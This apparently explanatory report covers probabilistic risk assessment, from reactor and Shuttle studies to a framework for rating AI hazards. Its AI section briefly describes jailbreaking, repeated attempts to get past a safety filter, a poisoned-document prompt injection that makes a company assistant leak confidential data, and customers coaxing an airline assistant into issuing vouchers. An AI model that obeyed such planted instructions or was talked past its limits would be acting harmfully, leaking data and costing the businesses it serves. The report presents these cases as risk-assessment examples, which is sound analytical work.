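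The Three Mile Island accident confirmed the study's ranking of dangers, though a single melt is little evidence of whether one in 20,000 was the right frequency. The accident also restored PRA's reputation, and the NRC says in a history of the study that WASH-1400 "was rescued by a major reactor accident". The Lewis review deserves some of the credit, because it had separated the good method from the unreliable total. If the NRC had thrown out both, it would have had less to build on after the accident.

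### NUREG-1150 and its two drafts

The NRC's next big study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The agency published a draft in February 1987 and then had several panels review it. The hardest questions were about what happens after a core melts, such as whether the containment would burst. Computer models gave conflicting results, and there was almost no experience to show which were right, so the team had relied heavily on judgement.

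The reviewers objected that too few people had supplied those judgements, that many of these people came from the laboratories doing the analysis, and that the team had not documented their reasoning well. The draft also showed many results as ranges without a clear statistical meaning. A reader could not tell whether the top of a range was a value with a 5% chance of being exceeded or just the highest result of a few calculations.

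The team redid both parts. It chose larger panels that included outside specialists, trained them in estimating probabilities and gave them time to study the evidence. The experts then gave their distributions individually and explained them in writing. The team averaged the distributions with equal weights, ran the results through a simulation and reported means, medians, and 5th and 95th percentiles.

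Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis group, chaired a further review of the second draft. The NRC set up this committee of American and foreign experts in June 1989 because it planned to use the study in its policy on severe accidents and considered the study's credibility critically important. The final version appeared in December 1990.

One of the five plants was Surry in Virginia, which Rasmussen's team had also analysed. For accidents starting inside the plant's systems, the new study gave a mean of 40 core melts per million reactor-years, with a 90% range from about 7 to 130. The top of this range is about 19 times the bottom, compared with 25 times in WASH-1400, so better elicitation did not widen the range for these accidents.

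The larger change was the inclusion of fires and earthquakes. At Surry, the mean estimate of core damage frequency from earthquakes alone was about 1.2 in 10,000 per year using Lawrence Livermore's estimates of ground shaking, and 2.5 in 100,000 using the Electric Power Research Institute's. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the other plant in both studies, fires contributed about 2 in 100,000, more than four times as much as accidents starting in the plant's own systems. The Lewis group had been right to doubt that fires and earthquakes were negligible. Most of the uncertainty missing from WASH-1400 may have been about accidents that its team had dismissed, and a more careful estimate of pump failures would not have shown it.

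The revisions did not produce agreement that reactors were safe enough. NUREG-1150 estimated that the chance of an early death for somebody living near a typical plant was well below the NRC's safety goal, but this gave no reassurance to people who rejected the goal or distrusted the inputs. In a later report, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plants' risk studies assumed that ageing caused no damage, that reactor vessels could not fail and that workers would make fewer mistakes than experience justified. Analysts can test those assumptions, but they cannot calculate how much risk a town should accept for electricity that other people use. Lewis and colleagues had also said that accidents were only part of the question, alongside nuclear waste and the spread of weapons.

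### Two estimates of the risk from influenza research

Biologists had a similar dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Supporters hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics feared that an infected laboratory worker would start one. Both sides broke the risk into the same two steps:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads widely, given that a worker is infected)

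In 2014, epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and health security specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. Based on outbreak models, they put the chance that one infected worker would start a large epidemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives about one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Because a pandemic could kill so many people, they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

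Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such experiments, replied in 2015 that the answer for his laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. That is more than twice the age of the universe and over three million times the interval implied by the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk estimates.

The estimates differed on both the chance of an infection and the chance that it would spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average infection rate for many laboratories. Fouchier objected that none of the four infections behind that average involved a virus, and he lowered the rate to allow for the extra precautions in Rotterdam. He also thought an infection was much less likely to spread, because the laboratory vaccinated its staff and could isolate and treat anyone who was exposed.

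Fouchier was right that an average can be misleading about an unusually careful laboratory, and four infections are a small sample. But his very low figure depends on multiplying several reductions as if they were independent, when one mistake could defeat several precautions. For example, a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't report it, and so gets neither isolation nor early treatment. If the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being unsound, as in Ord and colleagues' example, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000 a year, the overall risk is at least one in ten million a year. That is 3,300 times Fouchier's figure but a thousand times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

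Because both sides had published their inputs, other people could see which evidence would narrow the gap. The most useful would be records of how often workers are exposed, how often they fail to notice, and how well precautions work in practice. The US government had paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a larger assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Gryphon's 2016 report mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor to support confident estimates of absolute probabilities. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review procedure, but scientists still disagreed about whether the benefits of the research justified the risk.

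## How well past risk estimates have matched events

A critic can show that a calculation contains a mistake, but it usually takes accidents to show how far off the answer was.

### What an accident-free record can show

Suppose a study puts the frequency of core melts at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but the true frequency is ten times higher. A country runs 100 reactors for 20 years, which gives it 2,000 reactor-years of experience. If accidents happen independently at a steady frequency f, the number in T reactor-years follows a Poisson distribution:

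P(n accidents) = (fT)ⁿ e^(−fT) / n!

| Accidents in 2,000 reactor-years | If the study is right | If it is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% |
| One | 2% | 16% |
| Two or more | 0.02% | 1.8% |

No accident is the most likely result under either frequency. Someone who initially thought the two frequencies equally likely would be only 54% confident in the study after 20 years without an accident. A single accident would be much stronger evidence against the study, because it is eight times as likely if the study is wrong. An accident-free record would have to cover about 33,000 reactor-years to favour the study by 20 to 1.

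### Core melts and reactor-years

By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and three were at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in 2011. There was one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Greifswald in East Germany. That is one melt per 1,900 reactor-years or so, roughly ten times the frequency estimated in WASH-1400.

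Raju compared this record with estimates for three reactor designs that companies were building or hoping to build in India. The French company Areva estimated the frequency of core damage in its design at about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year, the American company Westinghouse estimated 5 in 10 million for its own, and India's nuclear operator estimated 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. Raju found that, even on assumptions that favoured the industry, the probability that the true frequency was as low as 1 in 10 million was about 4 in a trillion trillion.

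That result is weaker evidence against the companies' figures than it looks, because none of the eight reactors was of these designs. No one had estimated that Chernobyl would melt down only once in ten million years, for example. Raju makes a better argument with a second calculation, in which safety improves exponentially over time and varies between regions. The record was still virtually impossible to reconcile with the companies' figures. But this finding depends on assumptions about how fast safety improved, since the new designs had almost no record of their own.

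It is fairer to test the estimates for reactors that were already running. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) takes 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as the most conservative PRA figure for light-water reactors, the commonest type, and notes that this implies about one core-damage event where there had been three to five. How bad the mismatch is depends on what one counts:

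| Accidents counted | Observed frequency | Chance of at least this many if the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight reactors | 1 in 1,900 | 0.02% |
| Six, with Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 1 in 5,100 | 20% |

There is a case for the shorter list, because the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent, which melted 50 kg of fuel, may not meet the definition of "core damage" used in American PRAs. They define it as damage that could significantly affect public health if the radioactive material escaped. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* has a longer list of ten events in 19,000 reactor-years up to 2021, even with Fukushima counted once, but argues that the present risk is significantly lower than that rate.

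Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, write that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that PRA dramatically underestimates accident risk. That may well be true of the figures that companies give for new reactors. For existing reactors, the record suggests that the estimates were too low by a factor of perhaps two to ten. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, similarly estimate that the true risk at the time of WASH-1400 was 4 to 10 times the study's figure. They base this on Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years.

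### Do the defenders' replies work?

After Fukushima, NRC commissioner George Apostolakis started a project to answer comparisons of risk estimates with the accident record. In the resulting report, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical, although they differ in design, site and operation, and owners have improved them over time. Recent PRAs for 61 American reactors gave core damage frequencies from 4 to 100 in a million per year, with an average of about 50 in a million.

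Light-water reactors in the United States had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the risk were 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be 17%. At 1 in 10,000, the figure PRAs typically gave in the mid-1990s, it would be 32%. Neither chance is low enough to reject the estimates. But if every reactor is different, the record of other reactors can neither refute nor confirm a particular reactor's PRA. And when an accident leads owners to fix something that the PRA had missed, the fix lowers the risk from then on, but the omission shows that the earlier estimate was too low.

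Another reply is that the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, since one tsunami caused them all. Raju counts three anyway, because all three reactors contribute to the operating years. Three is the right count for estimating the average meltdown rate, but one is better for judging how surprising the record is, because the Poisson formula assumes independent events. However, the shared cause also points to a weakness in the method. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12. In Raju's example, if each generator failed independently in one year out of ten, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. An analyst who studies one reactor at a time can also miss that neighbouring reactors may need the same pumps and crews at once.

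Defenders also point out that some studies left out earthquakes and floods. WASH-1400 gave no numerical estimate for earthquakes, so a core melt caused by one would not prove its other numbers wrong. But defenders who argue this are admitting that the studies were incomplete, since a town near the plant needs to know the total risk, whatever the cause. The argument also doesn't work for companies selling new reactors. Areva and Westinghouse both said that their figures included external hazards, and Westinghouse concluded that these added little to the risk.

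Siu and colleagues say that PRAs do not make predictions, but they also use PRA results to calculate a 5% chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States in ten years, assuming that nothing changes. This calculation is a forecast. They compare a PRA to a model of two dice, in which seven is the most likely total but the next roll may be different. The comparison is correct about a single roll, but one can check the accuracy of such forecasts over enough decades and countries.

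### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle provides a better test, because it flew 135 missions and its risk was much higher. NASA lost *Challenger* during launch in 1986 and *Columbia* during re-entry in 2003. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

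Two Space Shuttles were lost in 135 missions. If the risk per mission were 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses would be 39%. If it were 1 in 100,000, as NASA managers estimated, the chance would be about one in a million. Their estimate was clearly wrong, but two losses are too few to establish whether the average risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 100.

Formal studies of Space Shuttle risk before and after *Challenger* disagreed. Benjamin and colleagues cite one early analysis that put the risk at 1 in 35 and another that put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Jones (2015) writes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that NASA adopted PRA to get more accurate figures, but a limited PRA in 1998, five years before the loss of *Columbia*, put the risk at 1 in 234. A larger one in 2006 put it at 1 in 67. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues report a figure of 1 in 85 in *2009 Space Shuttle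 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123.

Hamlin and colleagues say that their result "highly agrees" with the flight history, which by then was two losses in 129 missions, or 1 in 65. The agreement proves little, because NASA built the model after both accidents and knew what had caused them. The model also described the Shuttle as it was in 2009, while the flight history includes earlier, more dangerous versions.

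*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applies the late model to earlier shuttle flights to estimate how much more dangerous they were. Benjamin and colleagues give its result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays slightly higher figures from a newspaper report, with odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with the flight that destroyed *Challenger*. At those odds, the chance of completing the 24 flights before that one without a loss was only about 7%, so either NASA had been lucky or the hindsight estimate is somewhat too high.

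Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, even as engineers gained experience, and fell greatly only after the accidents. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a government directive, more pieces of debris struck the Shuttle and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the real risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. A good PRA might have given a risk of 1 in 50, for example, when the real risk was 1 in 10. That would still have been far more useful than the managers' figure.

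Benjamin and colleagues also compared the initial risk from all causes with the known risk for rockets, using failure rates from early and late launches. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta the two were almost equal, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to a PRA result to allow for unknown risks. This is sensible, but a margin anywhere between one and ten leaves a lot to judgement, and new designs need the largest margin but have the least evidence for choosing it.

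### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Researchers can also test a method without waiting for accidents, by having several competent teams assess the same plant. If their answers differ widely, most must be wrong. Seven European teams tried this between 1998 and 2001 in the ASSURANCE project, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran with Denmark's Risø laboratory. The plant stored ammonia, a toxic gas, and received it by ship, truck and pipeline. All the teams had the same documents and the same answers to their questions. Six estimated probabilities, and the seventh counted how many barriers would have to fail.

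Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results for eleven accidents, including these four:

| Accident | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 0.8 in a million | 4.6 in a million | 6 |
| The main refrigerated tank ruptures | 0.01 in a million | 1 in a million | 100 |
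| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 13 in a million | 8,000 in a million | 615 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 0.15 in a million | 2,100 in a million | 14,000 |

The teams also disagreed about the consequences. One team estimated that if a ship's tank ruptured, the ammonia would reach a given high concentration up to 65 metres away, while another estimated up to 10 kilometres.

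Many of the causes were mundane. One team considered a 10-metre length of a pipeline, while another considered 1,000 metres of the same pipeline. Some teams assumed that a certain pipe was in use all year, while another assumed only 20 hours. Teams chose different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same one. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, meaning it comes from the analysts' choices. They think scientific knowledge of most of the processes was good.

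Defining each accident more precisely could therefore remove much of the spread between teams' estimates. But a regulator normally sees one study by one team, and its stated uncertainty seldom covers the choices another team would have made. In 1986, Aniello Amendola, who worked at Ispra, described an earlier European benchmark on system reliability in which the individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between their estimates.

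### Four sceptics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better analysis cannot remove all such errors. In a system whose parts interact in complex ways and quickly affect each other, small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, so a PRA will miss the resulting accidents. Adding safety devices may not help, because they create more interactions. However, Perrow's theory does not predict how often these accidents happen, and they could be rare enough to accept even if they are inevitable in the long run.

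John Downer, another sociologist, is more concerned with what engineers believe. Their calculations rest on tests and theories, some of which will turn out to be wrong even if everyone has been careful. In Downer's account, airliners became very safe because manufacturers changed the designs slowly and learned from many crashes. Reactor builders have had far fewer accidents to learn from, so they have to rely on calculation for much of what aircraft manufacturers learn from experience. The contrast between Delta and the first Soyuz rockets supports this argument.

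Downer also listed the ways people defended risk assessment after Fukushima. They said that the assessment had not really failed, that any failure there had no bearing on other plants, that people had broken the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the problem. Each of these may be true in a given case, but someone who can always use one of them never has to admit that a PRA was wrong.

The physicist M. V. Ramana objects to the very low risk totals that companies publish. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, reports that he considers it misleading to say that Areva's reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. This is the easiest sceptical position to defend because, as with the collider studies, the chance of a serious mistake in an argument for such a low number is much larger than the number.

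Andrew Rae, Rob Alexander and John McDermid, who work on safety engineering, argued in 2014 that there was not enough evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general was fit for purpose. They replied to defenders, who often blame bad results on bad practice, that this defence works only if people can tell a bad assessment from a good one beforehand. They therefore collected the flaws that reviewers had found in past assessments and turned them into a scale for grading new ones. Asking for a way to tell them apart is reasonable, because the teams in ASSURANCE were all experienced, and nobody could have known from their reputations which of two estimates that differed by a factor of 14,000 was closer to the truth.

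### Rankings are more reliable than totals

The six teams that used probabilities agreed fairly well about which accidents were most and least likely. Four ranked the ship's unloading arm first, and all six put a truck tank rupture among the least likely. The team that counted barriers came to nearly the opposite conclusion, because it did not consider how strong each barrier was. This is good evidence that even poor probabilities can be better than none. The six teams agreed less about the accidents in the middle of the ranking. One ranked the truck's unloading arm second, while another put it in the lower half.

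Estimates for the parts of a PRA have also matched events better than estimates of overall risk. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC found the failure rates of individual components in operating experience to be generally consistent with the values in PRAs. The predicted reliability of whole safety systems was reasonably close to experience for four of the five types tested, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Some early estimates were conservative, with experts putting the frequencies of initiating events higher than later records did.

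A PRA can be useful for comparing two versions of a plant even when its estimate of total risk is badly wrong. Suppose a PRA estimates that pump failures cause 8 core melts in a million years and pipe breaks cause 2, for a total of 10. Better pumps that halve the pump failures would prevent 4 melts. If the analyst left out floods, which cause another 90, the total is wrong by a factor of ten. But the better pumps would still prevent 4 melts, and halving pump failures would still prevent more melts than halving pipe breaks.

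If a PRA leaves out floods, a plant's owner would not know that a flood wall might prevent far more damage than the fixes the PRA compares. Reactor PRAs used to cover only operation at full power, until a French study around 1990 found that the risk during shutdown could be comparable under some conditions. NASA also underrated the launch debris that destroyed the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. By 2009, after NASA had reduced the loss of foam and added inspections and repairs in orbit, launch debris had dropped from first to third among the dangers in its Shuttle PRA. The new ranking was useful for deciding what to fix next.

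PRA is therefore good for comparing dangers that analysts have already identified, but much weaker for showing that a technology is safe enough. Judging a technology against a risk threshold requires an estimate of its total risk, which is especially difficult for AI because the risk models are still untested.

### Near misses as a partial test

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they can reveal a mistake in a risk estimate sooner. At the invented plant, a near miss occurs when normal cooling stops and exactly one backup pump fails. With β at 0.1, the estimate is about 1.8 near misses and 0.11 meltdowns per 10,000 plant-years. If such plants had ten near misses in that time, their owners would know the estimate was too low, even if no core had melted.

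The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program uses a PRA model to estimate the probability that each near miss, or precursor, at an American reactor would have led to core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident frequency. Suppose that 2,000 reactor-years passed with no accidents but 51 precursors, 50 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage each and one with a 1 in 20 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.1, so the estimated frequency is 0.1/2,000, or 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Half of that comes from a single event, so the estimate is still sensitive to luck, but it uses 51 observations where a count of accidents would have used none.

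Comparing risk estimates with near misses is only a partial test, because the probability that a near miss would have become an accident comes from the same kind of model being tested. Near misses show how often the first steps of an accident happen, but they provide less evidence about how often the last safeguard fails, since it worked every time. Events are most informative when they don't fit the model at all. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, for example, led analysts to develop detailed models of fires.

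People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights before gas leaked through a seal and destroyed *Challenger*. Feynman objected that NASA had treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. The designers had not expected the seals to erode, so each damaged seal was evidence that they did not understand how the seals worked.

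## Mapping hazards and rating risk for general-purpose AI

People who assess a general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that can write essays, computer code and legal letters, have neither a defined purpose for the system nor a complete list of its parts. The Shuttle's engineers had both, although they misunderstood its seals.

### Why the reactor method is hard to transfer

Nobody can list every initiating event for a language model, because millions of people might use it in countless ways. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives some examples. A hostile user might trick the model into ignoring its safety rules (jailbreaking), somebody might change its behaviour by training it further, or the model might get an important fact wrong.

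The inside of the system is just as hard to analyze. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid, whose failure rates engineers can use to work out how reliable the grid is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that fault trees were made for hardware, which fails at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design. Engineers can inspect the design of ordinary software, but the developers of a language model design its learning process rather than what it learns.

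As with other software, a failure rate measured on one set of requests may be badly wrong for another. It may also be wrong for the next version of the model, which could appear within months and have new abilities.

Unlike a stuck valve, a person can also adapt, for example by rephrasing a request that the model refused. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time. If attempts are independent, the probability of succeeding at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Once one person has found a reliable trick, others can copy it.

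### Khlaaf's case for a defined domain

Khlaaf proposes assessing the risk of general-purpose AI one use at a time. Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators also certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that without such a domain, evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable", because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks.

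Khlaaf proposes describing the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. In one worked example, a program that looks for skin cancer may miss it in patients with darker skin because its training data contain too few images of such skin. Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable but leaves how to determine such likelihoods to other researchers.

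For a general-purpose model, the argument implies a separate assessment for every intended use. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application, from law to conservation, and each could include dozens of uses, more than a developer could realistically assess. A hospital could assess its own use, but it knows much less about the model than the developer does.

The argument is convincing for accidents but weaker for misuse. Fraud is outside the intended domain by definition, but a fraudster will use the model anyway unless something stops them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly covers both intended and unintended use in its discussion of how to set an assessment's scope. Defining a domain reduces misuse only if the developer can enforce it, for example by giving a railway's assistant access only to the timetable.

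### Listing what could go wrong

Wisakanto and colleagues instead designed their framework, PRA for AI, to cover the whole range of ways a system might harm society, with less detail on each. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They have turned the framework into a spreadsheet workbook that assessors can follow step by step.

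Assessors start by recording which version of the system they are assessing, how much access they have to it, what they assume about it (for instance, that it can't reach the internet) and the period the probabilities refer to, such as one year or five. They also choose one of eleven protocols, which range from a quick scan to a detailed study. Then they work through a taxonomy with four main categories:

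| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning, using software tools |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows that could enable harm | Cybersecurity, life sciences |
| Affordances | What its setting allows it to do | Access to tools, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Who or what could suffer | People's privacy, institutions, ecosystems |

The categories contain ten groups and about sixty narrower "aspects". For each aspect, assessors hold everything else fixed, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis because it is meant to find the one missing ability that now prevents a harm.

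Assessors also have to consider harm from both competence and incompetence. A system that reasons well across several fields might help somebody invent a new kind of fraud, while one that misjudges cause and effect might make disastrous decisions in a financial market. A combination of the two can be worse than either alone, as when a system plans very well but doesn't account for the side effects of its plan. Standard accuracy tests mostly detect incompetence, so it is useful to prompt assessors to look for harm a system could cause by performing well.

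Finally, aspects can be more dangerous in combination, as when a system with knowledge of computer security also has privileged access to a network. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and sixty aspects make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise assessors to look for combinations of three or more by collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

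### Tracing a pathway in both directions

To turn a listed hazard into a scenario, assessors trace a chain of events from some feature of the system to a harm. They can work forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe a company's AI assistant that answers questions by searching a store of documents. Traced forward, the chain of events starts with the assistant's ability to take in documents from outside. An outsider plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. Weeks later, the assistant retrieves that document to answer an employee's question, follows the hidden instructions and sends confidential data to the outsider.

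An assessor working backward would start with the leak and ask what it requires. The assistant must be able to see confidential data and send messages outside the company, and it must mistake text in a document for a command. These conditions sit under an AND gate, so removing any one of them blocks this pathway. The company can stop the assistant from sending messages outside, even if it does not know how to make the assistant ignore every hidden instruction.

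Assessors can use 26 "propagation operators" to describe how a harm spreads or grows along the chain. Suppose a diagnostic system performs slightly worse for one group of patients. Under "accumulation", small harms add up over time. Under "correlation", many hospitals use the same system and make the same mistakes, much as in a common-cause failure. Under "entrainment", doctors come to depend on the system, so it becomes hard to withdraw.

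Despite its name, an operator is an entry on a checklist, not a mathematical operation. "Correlation", for example, is a reminder that a thousand hospitals may err together, but it comes with no factor by which to multiply the harm. For most steps that involve society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely on structured judgement, supported by historical parallels where they exist.

### Severity levels and likelihood bands

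Assessors rate each scenario on a scale of six severity levels. The scale covers money, jobs, politics and the environment as well as deaths, which are the easiest to compare:

| Severity level | Deaths | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
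| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The boundaries are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55 and so on), so each level is wider than the one below it. Wisakanto and colleagues say this reflects how harms from AI can cascade, but they also chose the starting number to give a practical scale.

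The likelihood scale has nine bands, most of which span a factor of ten. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. No band covers probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

To choose a band, assessors split the scenario into steps. The simplest version is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

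Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as in an event tree, and also has to allow for the number of opportunities in the chosen period. The testers' 30% is a rate per attempt, so it can't go into a yearly estimate until somebody has judged how many people will try and how often.

### An example with vouchers

Suppose an airline has an AI assistant that can issue travel vouchers, and the worry is that customers will talk it into giving away $10 million worth within a year. That is the smallest loss that counts as severity level 1. An assessor might choose these bands:

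| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Customers can talk the assistant into issuing vouchers it shouldn't | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 |
| If so, somebody finds a reliable trick and shares it | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| If so, losses reach $10 million before the airline reacts | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 |

The thousandfold range in the last row covers three likelihood bands. A table in the workbook converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. For this row, the level could be 1, 2 or 3.

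If the three steps' probabilities are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, their product falls in the middle band two times out of three. The middle band is therefore the natural choice, which makes the risk level 2.

If a colleague argues that such tricks spread quickly online, the assessor might raise the likelihood of the second step to between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1. The whole range would then be ten times higher, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and the middle band would give risk level 3. If the loss could also reach $200 million at the same likelihood, the level would be 4. Together, the arguments about customers and money would double the original risk level, and testing the assistant would not settle either of them.

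The framework's best defence against this problem is that assessors must write down, for each scenario, their evidence, assumptions and possible biases, and how far the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. A critic who disagrees about the customers can then change that step and redo the multiplication, which readers of WASH-1400 often could not do.

When team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons in a procedure adapted from the Delphi method. They don't have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that anyone still holds after the discussion.

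### What the report card hides

The workbook produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of aspects and overall. It also shows how the risks are distributed among six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate table counts the scenarios in each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning.

The single-digit ratings are very crude. A 1 in 11,000 chance of 3.3 million deaths (300 expected deaths) gets a 4, while a 2% chance of 25 deaths (half an expected death) gets a 5. Kaplan and Garrick argued that expected loss isn't all that matters, but giving extra weight to large disasters would make this ranking look even worse. At the top of the scale, a 1% chance of killing 500 million people and a near-certainty of doing so both get a 9.

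Using the highest level also leaves out the combined risk of multiple scenarios. Suppose a system has a hundred independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000 people. Each one gets a 5, so the report card shows a 5. The chance that at least one happens is 39%, and a single scenario with that probability and the same death toll would get a 7.

Adding the probabilities would often be wrong because the taxonomy's categories overlap on purpose. The same break-in could be counted under cybersecurity knowledge, autonomy and damage to infrastructure. Fault-tree analysts solve this problem by simplifying the logic before they enter numbers, but the workbook has no equivalent step. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest linking related pathways in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. They leave easier methods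 for building one to future research. Until then, the report card can't show whether a system's total risk is below a risk threshold.

The rule also biases scores upward. If each of five assessors independently has a one in six chance of rating a scenario a band too high, the highest of their ratings is too high 60% of the time. Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid underestimates, which is reasonable when screening for dangers. But a larger team or a longer list of scenarios tends to produce a higher score for the same system, so scores are comparable only between assessments done the same way.

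### Has anyone tested it?

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* promises better coverage than ad hoc lists. This is plausible, since sixty prompts should bring up some hazards that a team would otherwise forget, but no published experiment compares the two, and any list leaves some completeness uncertainty. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Many of these must overlap, but the number suggests that any one list will miss some risks. A ready-made list can also narrow people's thinking. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists this kind of anchoring as a weakness of the framework, along with subjective probabilities, high cost and results that soon go out of date.

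There is also no published test of whether separate teams give the same system similar ratings. Evidence from elsewhere is discouraging. In the ASSURANCE project, the teams' estimates for one accident at an ordinary ammonia plant were more than four likelihood bands apart. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of mental-health AI. Agreement between individual ratings was below 0.4 on every factor, and only 0.09 on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items because they held different clinical principles. Comparing reasons, as PRA for AI requires, would reveal such differences but might not resolve them.

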